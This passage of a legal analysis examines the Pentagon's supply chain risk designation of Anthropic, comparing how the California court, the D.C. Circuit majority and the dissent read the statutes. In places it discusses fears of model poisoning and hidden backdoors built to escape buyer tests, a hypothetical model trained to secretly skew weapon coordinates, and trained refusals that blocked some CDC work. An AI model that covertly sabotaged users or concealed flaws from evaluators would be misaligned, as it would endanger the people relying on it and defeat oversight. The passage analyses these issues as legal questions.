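The last item refers to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's account of the September ruling, adds that press reports in the court record identified the supplier as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic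 suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

The memorandum also argued on technical grounds. Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that new data from Anthropic might make the model "drift," or perform worse. He argued that the Pentagon would be relying on a company it considered hostile for a system that it could not see into and that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors."

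By the summer the government had narrowed this theory. It no longer relied on the idea that Anthropic could reach into a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models." Anthropic, it said, might "poison" them, meaning train them to misbehave in ways that the buyer's tests may not reveal. The government's full theory therefore treats the usage limits as a veto, the veto as a reason for distrust, and the distrust as a reason to fear that Anthropic would hide a flaw in a future version of Claude.

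This theory conflates open refusal with covert tampering. Suppose a company sells mapping software under a contract that forbids using it to aim weapons. The Pentagon knows about the ban and can buy other software for that job. If the company instead hides code that shifts the coordinates whenever someone uses the software for targeting, the Pentagon relies on a capability it doesn't have and may not find out until a strike misses.

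Michael treated Anthropic's open refusal partly as evidence that it might tamper with its model. The refusal is some evidence of a motive, because a company that thinks a use of its product is gravely wrong has a reason to prevent it. But it is also evidence against a plan to sabotage the model, because a company with such a plan could have accepted the Pentagon's terms, kept the contract and avoided suspicion.

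Nobody disputes that covert tampering falls within both definitions, so a designation based on fear of tampering depends mainly on the evidence for that fear. Whether the contract limits themselves can support a designation depends on what the statutes mean by "sabotage," "subvert" and "manipulate."

### The California court's reading

Judge Lin rejected Michael's claim that an "operational veto" met the definition. She read section 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks," not at "overt, public positions" about contract terms. She also cited the Senate committee's original warning about malicious code from suppliers. She wrote that Anthropic's position in the negotiations did not appear to be related to that kind of conduct.

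The word "covert" does not appear in section 3252, so she had to infer it from the verbs. The inference is mostly sound, because someone who subverts a system usually works from within, and anyone who maliciously adds an unwanted function will normally hide it so that the customer doesn't remove it. "Sabotage" fits less well, because it can be done openly, as when a worker smashes a machine in front of his supervisor.

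All three verbs may be better understood as describing acts that make a system worse than the people relying on it have reason to expect. Such acts are usually secret, but they can also be open. Judge Lin's result would be the same on this reading, because a contract term that the Pentagon has read does not corrupt or damage anything.

The government also pointed to Anthropic's "hostile public statements" and the executive's comment as signs that the company might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. Judge Lin accepted that sabotage would qualify as a supply chain risk but found that the government had not explained the "inferential leap" from openly insisting on contract terms to committing sabotage in secret.

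Judge Lin worried more about what the Pentagon's reasoning would mean for other suppliers. Many defense technology companies could slip an unwanted function into an update without anyone noticing. If that ability plus the Pentagon's distrust were enough, any stubborn vendor would count as a supply chain risk, and the statute's limits on the Secretary would be "meaningless." The Pentagon could also avoid the rules that protect contractors from unfair debarment by calling a difficult supplier a risk. The statute permits an exclusion only when it is "necessary to protect national security," and she thought that requirement would mean little if the Pentagon could meet it by finding a supplier arrogant.

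The government replied that it has special expertise in predicting supply chain risk and that the court should be "most deferential." She answered that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of a basis for suspicion.

Under Judge Lin's reading, an official's distrust of a supplier is not itself the risk, but it can support a finding of risk if it rests on facts such as a lie about an earlier security flaw. Such a lie would give officials good reason to distrust the supplier and would help show that it might deceive them again.

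### The D.C. Circuit majority's reading

Section 4713 uses "manipulate" where section 3252 uses "subvert," and the D.C. Circuit majority relied on "manipulate," the broader verb. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that a supplier poses a covered risk if it might "manipulate" how its product is built or runs and thereby "deny" the customer some function.

The majority gave both verbs neutral dictionary meanings, which CCIA quotes. To manipulate is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow." The majority concluded that the listed verbs require neither a bad motive nor secrecy. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

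Applying these meanings to Anthropic requires distinguishing the ways it restricts Claude. It trains some refusals into the model and sets other limits by contract. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but the monitoring on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

The restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude fit the majority's definition almost word for word. Katsas's opinion notes that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of general principles it wrote for the model. Under the definition, this training skillfully controls the model's design, and Claude denies the user a function when it declines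 a task as a result.

The usage limits are harder to fit within the definition because they were only contract terms. Katsas connected them to it through the Pentagon's uncertainty about how Claude would perform. He wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "[o]n more than one occasion," and that a more recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended."

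The reasoning appears to be that a company that forbids a use by contract, and regularly trains restrictions into its models, might train this restriction into the next one. This is more modest than Michael's theory because it treats the usage limits as a reason to expect a change in Claude's design and doesn't depend on the contract clause being a form of manipulation. Anthropic could also meet the definition without being a saboteur, even if it announced the new restriction in advance and had good motives.

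The majority took the same approach to technical access. Anthropic argued that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for changing or disabling a deployed model. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The Pentagon could keep using an old model that Anthropic could not alter, but it would fall behind as better models appeared. On this reasoning, the risk lay largely in future versions.

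That risk is harder to manage because AI models are opaque. Engineers can't read a model's restrictions in its code, as they might with ordinary software, so they have to test for them. Bloomberg Government reported that at the oral argument in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify the Pentagon's concern.

But opacity cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Opacity could justify keeping all such models away from certain tasks. To exclude only Anthropic, the Pentagon also needed a reason to think Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to restrict or alter its models.

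The majority gave the Pentagon considerable latitude on that point, citing the need for "more deference" on questions that involve "assessments of national security." This deference is most appropriate for predictions, such as whether Anthropic would build its usage limits into a later model. It is a weaker basis for deciding what Congress meant by "manipulate," a question of law that the majority answered mainly by analyzing the text.

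### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson's dissent focused on the definition. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the legislative history, and reached the opposite result. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she read it to mean something similar. On that reading, the act must be both intentionally subversive and deceptive, so the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

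The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the act. This appears to be a mistake, perhaps a missing "not," because the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her dissent support the opposite conclusion.

She called the government's definition "sterilized," apparently because it removes the hostile sense that the word has in context. CCIA quotes her as saying that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. This is one of her better points, because a statute about "the risk that any person may" do something seems to address conduct that the buyer can neither count on nor rule out. The buyer already knows about limits that a supplier has announced.

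The word "maliciously" also supports her reading. If "manipulate" means only to control skillfully, it covers someone who adds an unwanted function without malice, and Congress would have had no reason to require malice a few words earlier. The majority's definition also covers most acts of sabotage, which makes the specific verbs largely redundant.

The majority can reasonably reply that section 4713 added "extract data" to the list. Software companies often collect data from their customers for harmless reasons, so the list does not consist entirely of plainly hostile acts. Congress also chose "manipulate" instead of copying "subvert" from the earlier statute. But Congress was concerned with espionage in 2018, and in that context "extract data" more naturally means stealing data than collecting it with the customer's knowledge.

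"Deny" is similarly ambiguous. In computer security it usually means keeping legitimate users out of a system, as in a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. That meaning fits well beside "surveil" and "disrupt." The majority reads "deny" as refusing to grant something, as a person does when turning down a request. An AI model that declines a soldier's instruction fits both meanings, so the choice between them matters less for AI than it would for a router.

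On balance, Henderson's reading fits the text better, mainly because it gives the word "maliciously" a purpose. Her claim that sabotage requires deception is less well supported, since a saboteur can act openly and section 4713 does not mention deception.

Her dissent also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would know it had to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat." The majority's definition does not depend on how reasonable the supplier's limits are, so the warning could apply to a limit that most people would support.

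### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic made a similar argument to the full court in October. It warned that the Secretary and other officials would hold "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The petition also claims that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with the California decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Senate committee's focus on hostile states and other bad actors may carry some weight with the full court. Frazier acknowledges that legislative history does not settle a case but notes that Supreme Court justices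 with different approaches have recently been willing to look beyond a statute's text.

An agency head must make the required findings about necessity and milder measures and follow the procedure, so "virtually unchecked" is too strong a description of the whole statute. But the definition of supply chain risk is the main limit on which kinds of supplier behavior can justify an exclusion. If it covers any control over what a product will do, nearly every software company meets it, including one whose program stops working when its license expires. The remaining protection then depends on how closely courts examine the agency's judgment about necessity, and this panel was deferential.

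Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the broad reading could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. The majority's definition also covers a company that restricts its product quietly, but a contractor may reasonably think that a private disagreement is less likely to provoke the Secretary.

### The best case for the majority

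Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, was the named amicus on the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. His criticism of the California ruling a month earlier contains the basic defense of the majority's approach. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses.

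If that uncertainty is the danger, the supplier's motives hardly matter. A ship's crew under missile attack is in the same trouble whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer caused its software not to respond. Section 4713 is meant to protect systems before something goes wrong, and it does not require officials to blame anyone. Requiring proof of malice would also seriously hinder officials, who can rarely know what a company intends.

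The argument is strongest for how AI models learn to refuse. A buyer of ordinary software can plan around a clear restriction. But Anthropic trains Claude partly on broad principles, which its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described as including "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance." Nobody can list in advance every request that a model trained this way will decline. Even if Anthropic fully disclosed its principles, the Pentagon might not know how Claude would respond to a new kind of mission. The distinction between disclosed and hidden restrictions, which both Judge Lin and Judge Henderson relied on, is therefore less clear for AI than for other products.

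Even so, this argument does not quite justify what the Pentagon did. The same uncertainty affects any model whose developer trains it to weigh competing values, and it would have remained if Anthropic had dropped both usage limits. That uncertainty is a reason to test AI models thoroughly or keep them out of the most dangerous jobs, but it is a poor reason to exclude one company for rejecting a contract term. Yet when the majority dismissed Anthropic's free speech claim, Katsas wrote that the exclusion was based on the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term" that the Pentagon considered essential.

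The majority can answer that the refusal made Anthropic riskier than suppliers that had accepted the term. Those suppliers would break their promise to allow all lawful uses if they trained a restriction on one of those uses into a model, while Anthropic had made no such promise. This difference affects how likely Anthropic was to restrict a future model, but it does not show that an open restriction is the kind of harm Congress had in mind.

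### How much of the split comes from the statutes' words

According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions in the California case under the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that they did not control the meaning of the 2018 act. The government had taken the same position a few weeks earlier. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the court the two determinations were "distinct agency actions" with different statutory authorities, scopes and procedures.

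The differences in the two statutes' wording matter. "Adversary," "subvert" and "degrade" in one suggest hostility or damage, while "person" and "manipulate" in the other need not. Applying each court's method to the other statute is one way to measure how much the wording explains the courts' disagreement.

Even if the D.C. Circuit majority had consulted a dictionary, it would probably have had trouble applying section 3252 to Anthropic, because the definitions of "adversary" and "subvert" do not easily fit an honest supplier that insists on its terms. The majority's acceptance of Judge Lin's conclusions suggests it would have had this difficulty.

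Judge Lin's method would probably have led to a different result in the D.C. Circuit. She relied on the references to sabotage and to maliciously introducing an unwanted function, and section 4713 contains both. She would probably have read "manipulate" as another kind of covert interference, as Henderson did.

The different wording therefore explains how both rulings can stand, but not why Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. Katsas and Henderson read the same words but disagreed about whether openly controlling what a product will do is enough like sabotaging it. Judge Lin's reasoning is closer to Henderson's on that point.

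The judges also emphasized different restrictions. Judge Lin focused mainly on the usage limits, which were only written terms, while the majority gave weight to refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude. A trained refusal changes the product itself, so "manipulate" describes it more naturally than it describes a written limit.

### Four ways a supplier might restrict its product

Only the second of these cases has occurred, so most of the answers are inferences from the judges' reasoning. The answers cover only the definitions, and an agency would still have to meet each statute's other requirements.

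| Supplier's conduct | Section 3252, as the California court reads it | Section 4713, as the majority reads it | Section 4713, as the dissent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses that it can shut the product off remotely | No, unless an enemy might hijack the shut-off | Yes | No, unless an outsider might hijack the shut-off |
| Trains refusals into a commercial AI model | No | Yes | No |
| Openly ends support during a war | No | Probably, if the product then stops working | No |
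| Hides a guardrail from the buyer | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon drone software and states in the contract that it can disable the software remotely if the Pentagon stops paying. Under the majority's reading, this is a supply chain risk because the company controls the software and could use that control to deny its use. Judge Lin and Judge Henderson would treat the shut-off as a contract term that the Pentagon can accept or reject. But a hostile government might break in and use the shut-off, and that possibility would meet either definition without any accusation against the company.

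The case is harder if the company threatens to ground the drones during a battle unless the Pentagon changes its policy. The company is hiding nothing, but most people would call it sabotage if it carried out the threat. If the statutes strictly required secrecy, they would not cover this threat. Judge Lin could probably still find it covered, since the threat gives officials a reason to expect sabotage. Henderson's requirement of "deceptive means" is more difficult to meet.

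**Trained refusals.** In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. An agency that studies dangerous diseases may well ask questions that a model for the general public should not answer. The government cited the incident repeatedly in its California briefs. According to the California court, once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

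Under the majority's reading, the refusals still count toward a risk of sabotage because Anthropic had designed Claude to decline certain requests. Anthropic's willingness to fix the problem matters only to whether an exclusion would be necessary. That reading also covers Claude's refusal to help make chemical weapons, which few people would want to remove. Judges Lin and Henderson would see a supplier applying its general safety rules to a customer that needed a different version.

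A supplier might object to a war and announce that it will stop providing updates and repairs. Judge Lin and Judge Henderson would not call this sabotage, though it might be a breach of contract. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to compel the supplier to continue.

The majority's definition fits better, since both statutes list "maintenance" among the things someone might interfere with. If the software depends on the supplier's servers and stops when the supplier disconnects them, the supplier has denied its use. But if the existing version keeps running, it is hard to argue that the supplier has "skillfully" controlled anything by declining to do more work.

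Suppose an AI company accepts "all lawful uses" but secretly trains its model to give slightly wrong coordinates when it detects an autonomous weapon. This is deceptive and intentionally subversive, so it meets Henderson's standard as well as the majority's. It is also the kind of covert act that Judge Lin described. The only doubt under section 3252 is whether a company acting from conscience is an "adversary," and secretly making the military's weapons miss would be strong evidence that it is.

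This is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic, and if the Pentagon had enough evidence for that fear, it would not have needed the majority's broad reading. The company might instead restrict the model by accident, for example because training against violent content also makes the model reluctant to identify targets. Neither Judge Lin's reading nor Judge Henderson's would cover an accidental restriction, because nobody intended to subvert anything. Even the majority's definition does not clearly fit, since the company never meant to control that part of the model's behavior.

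## Less intrusive measures and the steps required inside the government

Even if a supplier meets the definition of a supply chain risk, the Pentagon cannot exclude it until the Secretary finds in writing that exclusion is "necessary to protect national security" and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce the risk. Hegseth's letters under both statutes stated these findings. The California court concluded that he had never actually made the second finding, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted it.

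### What the findings require

The findings overlap but differ, because excluding a supplier might be unnecessary even when no less intrusive measure is available, for example if the agency is about to retire the only system at risk.

Read literally, the second finding would block almost every exclusion, because nearly any precaution reduces a risk a little. Congress more likely meant measures that would reduce the risk to a level the Pentagon can accept. The word "reasonably" also lets officials reject a measure that would work but cost too much or take too long.

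Judge Lin read the finding together with the Secretary's duty under section 3252 to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. In her view, this explanation keeps the finding from becoming a formality and preserves the analysis for later oversight.

A real finding would identify the risk, list the measures that might reduce it, and give a reason for rejecting each one. For example, Hegseth could have written that the Pentagon's tests could miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, that the current version of Claude would soon be outdated, and that ending the Pentagon's own agreement would leave Claude inside other companies' products. That explanation could fit on one page, and a court would probably defer to it if the record supported it.

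### The milder tools

The Pentagon had many ordinary ways to limit its reliance on Anthropic. The procurement rules cited in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief let agencies stop work under a contract, change its terms, or end it "for convenience," meaning even if the supplier is not at fault. They also let officials judge whether a bidder or proposed subcontractor is fit for the work. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, urged Judge Lin to let the government keep such options, including telling prime contractors on specific contracts not to use Anthropic.

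| Measure | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Not renewing the July 2025 agreement | Direct purchases after the agreement expires | Use before then, or Claude in other companies' products |
| Ending the agreement for convenience | Further direct purchases under it | Claude in other companies' products |
| Telling prime contractors not to use Anthropic | Use of Claude on those contracts | Use on contracts that officials overlook |
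| Testing each model before use | Refusals and errors that appear in the tests | A hidden flaw designed to escape the tests |
| Refusing new versions | Harmful changes in later versions | Flaws in the current version, or the cost of falling behind |
| Contract terms requiring notice and approval of changes | Unexpected restrictions from an honest supplier | Deliberate deception |
| Suspension or debarment | New government contracts and many subcontracts | Existing contracts, or subcontracts for commercial off-the-shelf products |

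The Pentagon and outside cloud providers were already evaluating each new model before approving it. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. The California court found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. The government did not rebut evidence that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own and that Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one. The Pentagon also did not dispute that it controls when to deploy a future model.

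If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would openly train new refusals into Claude, testing and a duty to disclose changes would address much of the problem, because the Pentagon could decline a version that refused too much. These measures are weaker against deliberate poisoning, since no set of tests covers every situation and a dishonest supplier could ignore its duty to disclose.

Refusing new versions of Claude would prevent later poisoning, but the Pentagon would have to keep using an aging model. It could also stop using Claude altogether, with the help Amodei had offered, and remove both dangers from its own systems.

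The government's best reply was that ordinary procurement powers would not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The Pentagon had mostly obtained Claude through other companies, so ending its direct agreement with Anthropic would have removed only part of the risk.

Judge Lin answered that the Michael memorandum never mentioned subcontractors as a reason for the designation. Her answer is strong because courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. She also noted that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts worth more than $45,000 with a suspended or debarred company.

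That second answer is weaker because refusing a contract term is not a ground for debarment. Debarment normally applies across the executive branch, so it can be more intrusive than an exclusion from the Pentagon's national security systems. The exception for commercial off-the-shelf products might also cover the ordinary version of Claude.

More realistically, the Pentagon could have told prime contractors not to use Anthropic, one contract at a time. This would have been slow, but the designation required the same work, since officials still had to write the restriction into their contracts. The designation may have given them a firmer legal basis for the restriction, and the Pentagon could have cited that as a reason for choosing it.

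### The required steps and what the record shows

Section 3252 and the Pentagon's regulations together require five steps before an exclusion: consultation, a risk assessment, a joint recommendation, a written determination and notice to Congress. Since the 2024 amendment, only the regulations have required the risk assessment and the joint recommendation. But courts generally require agencies to follow their own regulations until they change them.

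The officials who signed the joint recommendation wrote that they had consulted procurement and other relevant officials, and Judge Lin did not find a violation of the consultation requirement.

Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulation assigns this task to the under secretary responsible for intelligence. He later declared that his office had taken over supply chain risk assessments for AI because of its expertise, after several reorganizations in 2025. But he did not claim that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that the Pentagon had amended the regulation, so the California court found a violation.

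Michael's expertise was a sensible reason to involve his office. But the regulation also usefully separates the person who assesses a supplier from the people negotiating with it. Michael had spent three months trying to get Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, and he treated its conduct in those talks as evidence of danger. An intelligence official might have agreed with him, but would not have been assessing a company he was negotiating with.

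**Joint recommendation.** The recommendation came from the correct officials, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the chief information officer. They wrote that they were relying on a risk analysis from the chief information officer, but they attached Michael's analysis. In either case, the intelligence under secretary had not written the analysis.

Hegseth's written determination included the required statement about less intrusive measures, but the record does not show which measures, if any, anyone had considered. Michael later declared that the Pentagon had considered whether something short of exclusion and removal could reduce the risk, but he did not name an alternative either.

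Judge Lin wrote in her March order that the Pentagon "flouted procedural safeguards required by Congress." In August she called Hegseth's statements boilerplate and inferred that he had asserted the finding without doing the analysis to support it. Congress required a written determination and an explanation to its committees, so the Pentagon can hardly expect a court to assume that an unrecorded analysis took place, though officials may have discussed alternatives without writing anything down.

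**Letters to Congress.** Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees when he made the designation. None discussed the less intrusive measures he had considered or explained why they would not work. This omission was serious because, without a hearing for the supplier, the committees are the main outside check that section 3252 provides, and they could not easily question reasons Hegseth had not given them.

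### Whether the errors were harmless

The Pentagon argued that its procedural errors under section 3252 were harmless. The APA requires courts to consider whether an error caused any prejudice, so an agency does not have to redo a decision because of an error that did not affect it. The Pentagon had some basis for arguing that following the rules would not have changed the result, because Hegseth was plainly committed to the designation and Congress had not asked for further information.

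Judge Lin rejected the harmless-error defense. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure used or the decision reached. She also cited a D.C. Circuit ruling that a complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. She reasoned that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that Congress's silence after an inadequate notice did not show how it would have responded to a proper one.

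Hegseth probably would not have changed his mind, since he had called his decision "final" before Michael finished the risk assessment. But excusing the errors for that reason would reward officials for making up their minds before taking the required steps, because skipping those steps would then be easier to call harmless.

The procedural errors alone might not have led Judge Lin to cancel the designation. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and sent the listing back to the Pentagon without canceling it. Judge Lin distinguished that case partly because she had also found that Anthropic's designation violated the substance of section 3252.

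### The same findings under section 4713

Section 4713 requires the same two findings, as Katsas notes in his opinion. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had not reasonably considered narrower procurement actions or operational controls. In its brief, it relied on *City of Brookings Municipal Telephone Company v. FCC*, a 1987 D.C. Circuit decision that requires agencies to consider responsible alternatives and explain why they reject them.

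The majority accepted a much simpler justification than Judge Lin had looked for. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor.

Contractors find it hard to trace Claude's work in their software, so sorting permitted uses from forbidden ones across the whole defense industry could have taken a long time. That is a good reason not to attempt it, but it does not apply to testing new models or requiring Anthropic to disclose changes. It also does not fully justify excluding Claude from everything the Pentagon buys, because officials can separate weapons systems from routine office work without examining every use.

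The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's March motion called this contradictory because the Pentagon was banning other contractors from using Claude in the meantime. The Pentagon could reply that it needed time to find a replacement and that the main danger came from future versions. But if existing versions were safe enough to use for six months, refusing updates was a workable precaution for at least that long. To justify its decision fully, the Pentagon would have had to address why it could not keep refusing them.

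The majority also applied the harmless-error rule, but to the lack of advance notice to Anthropic. The company had since responded to the Pentagon's reasons, and Hegseth had refused in June to reconsider, so the majority concluded that Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. This reasoning would not easily excuse the errors that Judge Lin found under section 3252, because a later reply from Anthropic cannot replace an explanation that the Secretary must give Congress.

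CCIA notes that Judge Henderson's dissent focused entirely on the definition of supply chain risk. She therefore did not decide whether less intrusive measures were available. On her reading of the definition, the Pentagon had not identified a covered risk that it needed to reduce.

### The threat to compel supply

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened, as an alternative, to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the usage limits. The act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, allows the President to require companies to accept defense orders and prioritize them over other work.

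Hegseth did not carry out this threat, and it is not clear that he could have. Regulations under the act allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were among those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic already changed its usage policy for different customers.

Judge Lin thought the threat to use the act undermined the designation, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it." But a supplier can be both essential and a threat. If only one factory makes a vital submarine part and officials suspect that a spy works there, the Navy both needs the factory and has reason to worry about it.

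The Pentagon's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude is harder to reconcile with excluding the company as a supplier. Forcing delivery would have kept Claude in military systems and given Anthropic a new grievance. An official who seriously feared that Anthropic would poison its models would have had little reason to do that. The threat makes more sense if the Pentagon's real concern was the usage limits, since it was trying to get Claude without them. But by the summer, the government was defending the section 3252 designation mainly by citing the fear of poisoning.

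One week before Hegseth found that nothing short of exclusion was reasonably available, he was still willing to use Claude if Anthropic dropped its usage limits. Heck's undisputed account indicates that Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe, insecure or vulnerable to compromise. The Pentagon could argue that it became more suspicious after the meeting, when Amodei publicly rejected the ultimatum, but the dispute over the limits and the December proposal that Michael described as a demand for operational approval were both months old by then.

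## Whether Anthropic was owed notice and a chance to answer

The two letters Anthropic received on March 4 took effect at once, before the company had seen the evidence behind them. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon should have warned it first and listened to its reply. A right to such a hearing can come from a statute or from the Constitution. Section 4713 normally requires advance notice, but section 3252 does not. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without "due process of law," which can require notice even when the statute does not.

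The California court found that the Pentagon had violated the Fifth Amendment. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the same constitutional claim against the section 4713 designation, along with Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon had skipped the statutory notice.

### Notice and urgency under section 4713

Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before the agency head decides. The agency head may postpone these steps for an "urgent national security interest," but must then hear from the supplier as soon as practicable.

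Hegseth used this exception. In its October petition to the full court, which Bot Mutiny quotes, Anthropic complains that he invoked the urgent interest "in a single conclusory sentence." According to the petition, the Pentagon first disclosed its factual basis, the Michael memorandum, on March 19. By then the exclusion had been in force for two weeks and Anthropic had already sued.

The exception makes most sense when a warning would be dangerous, as it might be if a supplier could sabotage a system before officials removed it. Michael's original theory fit that description, since he feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But Hegseth had threatened the designation in person on February 24 and announced it publicly on February 27, days before he signed the formal determination, so Anthropic could hardly have learned anything new from a private notice. Hegseth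 also intended to keep using Claude for up to six months.

A better argument for urgency is that contractors were still building Claude into military systems, which would make it harder to remove later. Katsas's opinion attributes the risk to Claude's "continued integration" into the Pentagon's systems. But the Pentagon could probably have used its ordinary contract powers to pause new work with Claude for the 30 days Anthropic needed to respond.

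When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it listed the meaning of an urgent national security interest among the case's "novel and difficult questions," according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Morse describes the September ruling as upholding an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds. But the majority's harmless-error reasoning depends on what happened afterward, so it would support the same result whether or not the situation was urgent.

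Judge Henderson's dissent did not address notice, so her vote does not show whether she thought the Pentagon had given Anthropic a fair hearing.

The petition argues that the majority was wrong to excuse the missing notice. Congress put the supplier's response before the decision, when it is most likely to make a difference. If a later response is always enough, an agency can skip the 30 days whenever it likes and hear from the supplier after the exclusion has begun. TechNet and the other trade groups also objected that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without the procedures that debarment requires.

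### Section 3252 and the limits of a statute's silence

Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to notify the affected company. In its letter, the Pentagon offered Anthropic an appeal within thirty days, but only after the exclusion took effect. It did not disclose the written determination or its supporting documents until Anthropic had gone to court.

The government argued that this satisfied due process because section 3252 allows the Pentagon to limit what it discloses about a designation. Judge Lin answered that an agency following a statute must still obey the Constitution. There was also no evidence that secrecy had been an obstacle, since the government later filed its entire administrative record on the California court's public docket.

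The judge left section 3252 intact because she accepted that many designations under it need no prior hearing. She found that Anthropic's designation did require one, because Anthropic was a domestic company with substantial federal business and the government had not shown an emergency.

### A damaged name and a lost legal right

A due process claim requires an interest that the Constitution protects, and damage to a company's reputation is not enough by itself. Under the "stigma-plus" test, the government must have both damaged the company's reputation and taken away a legal right. A company can also meet this requirement if the stigma is so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its trade.

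The test goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who posted signs in a town's liquor stores forbidding sales of alcohol to a named woman. The Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing before the signs went up. It explained in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that the ban on sales had been critical because it took away a right that other residents had, in addition to the humiliation of the posting.

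**Stigma.** The designation officially labeled Anthropic a national security risk, and the President said the company was putting American lives in danger. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Judge Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the challenged measures in March. The government's point deserves slightly more weight than she gave it, because her injunction did not affect the section 4713 designation, which remained in force while the company grew. But a label can harm a company even while it prospers, and this one is especially damaging to a defense contractor.

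Companies generally have a right to be considered for federal contracts on the same terms as others, though none is entitled to receive one. Anthropic lost that right for national security systems under the section 3252 designation, and for much more under the two posts. The government objected that some agencies had not yet complied by the time of the injunction. Judge Lin looked instead at what the orders prohibited, because a company barred from competing has lost its eligibility even if some agencies are slow to enforce the bar.

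### Weighing the interests under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Once a protected interest is at stake, courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process is due. They weigh the private interest, along with the risk of a mistake and the value of additional safeguards, against the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing. But he had already had a chance to respond in writing to the government's reasons, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted.

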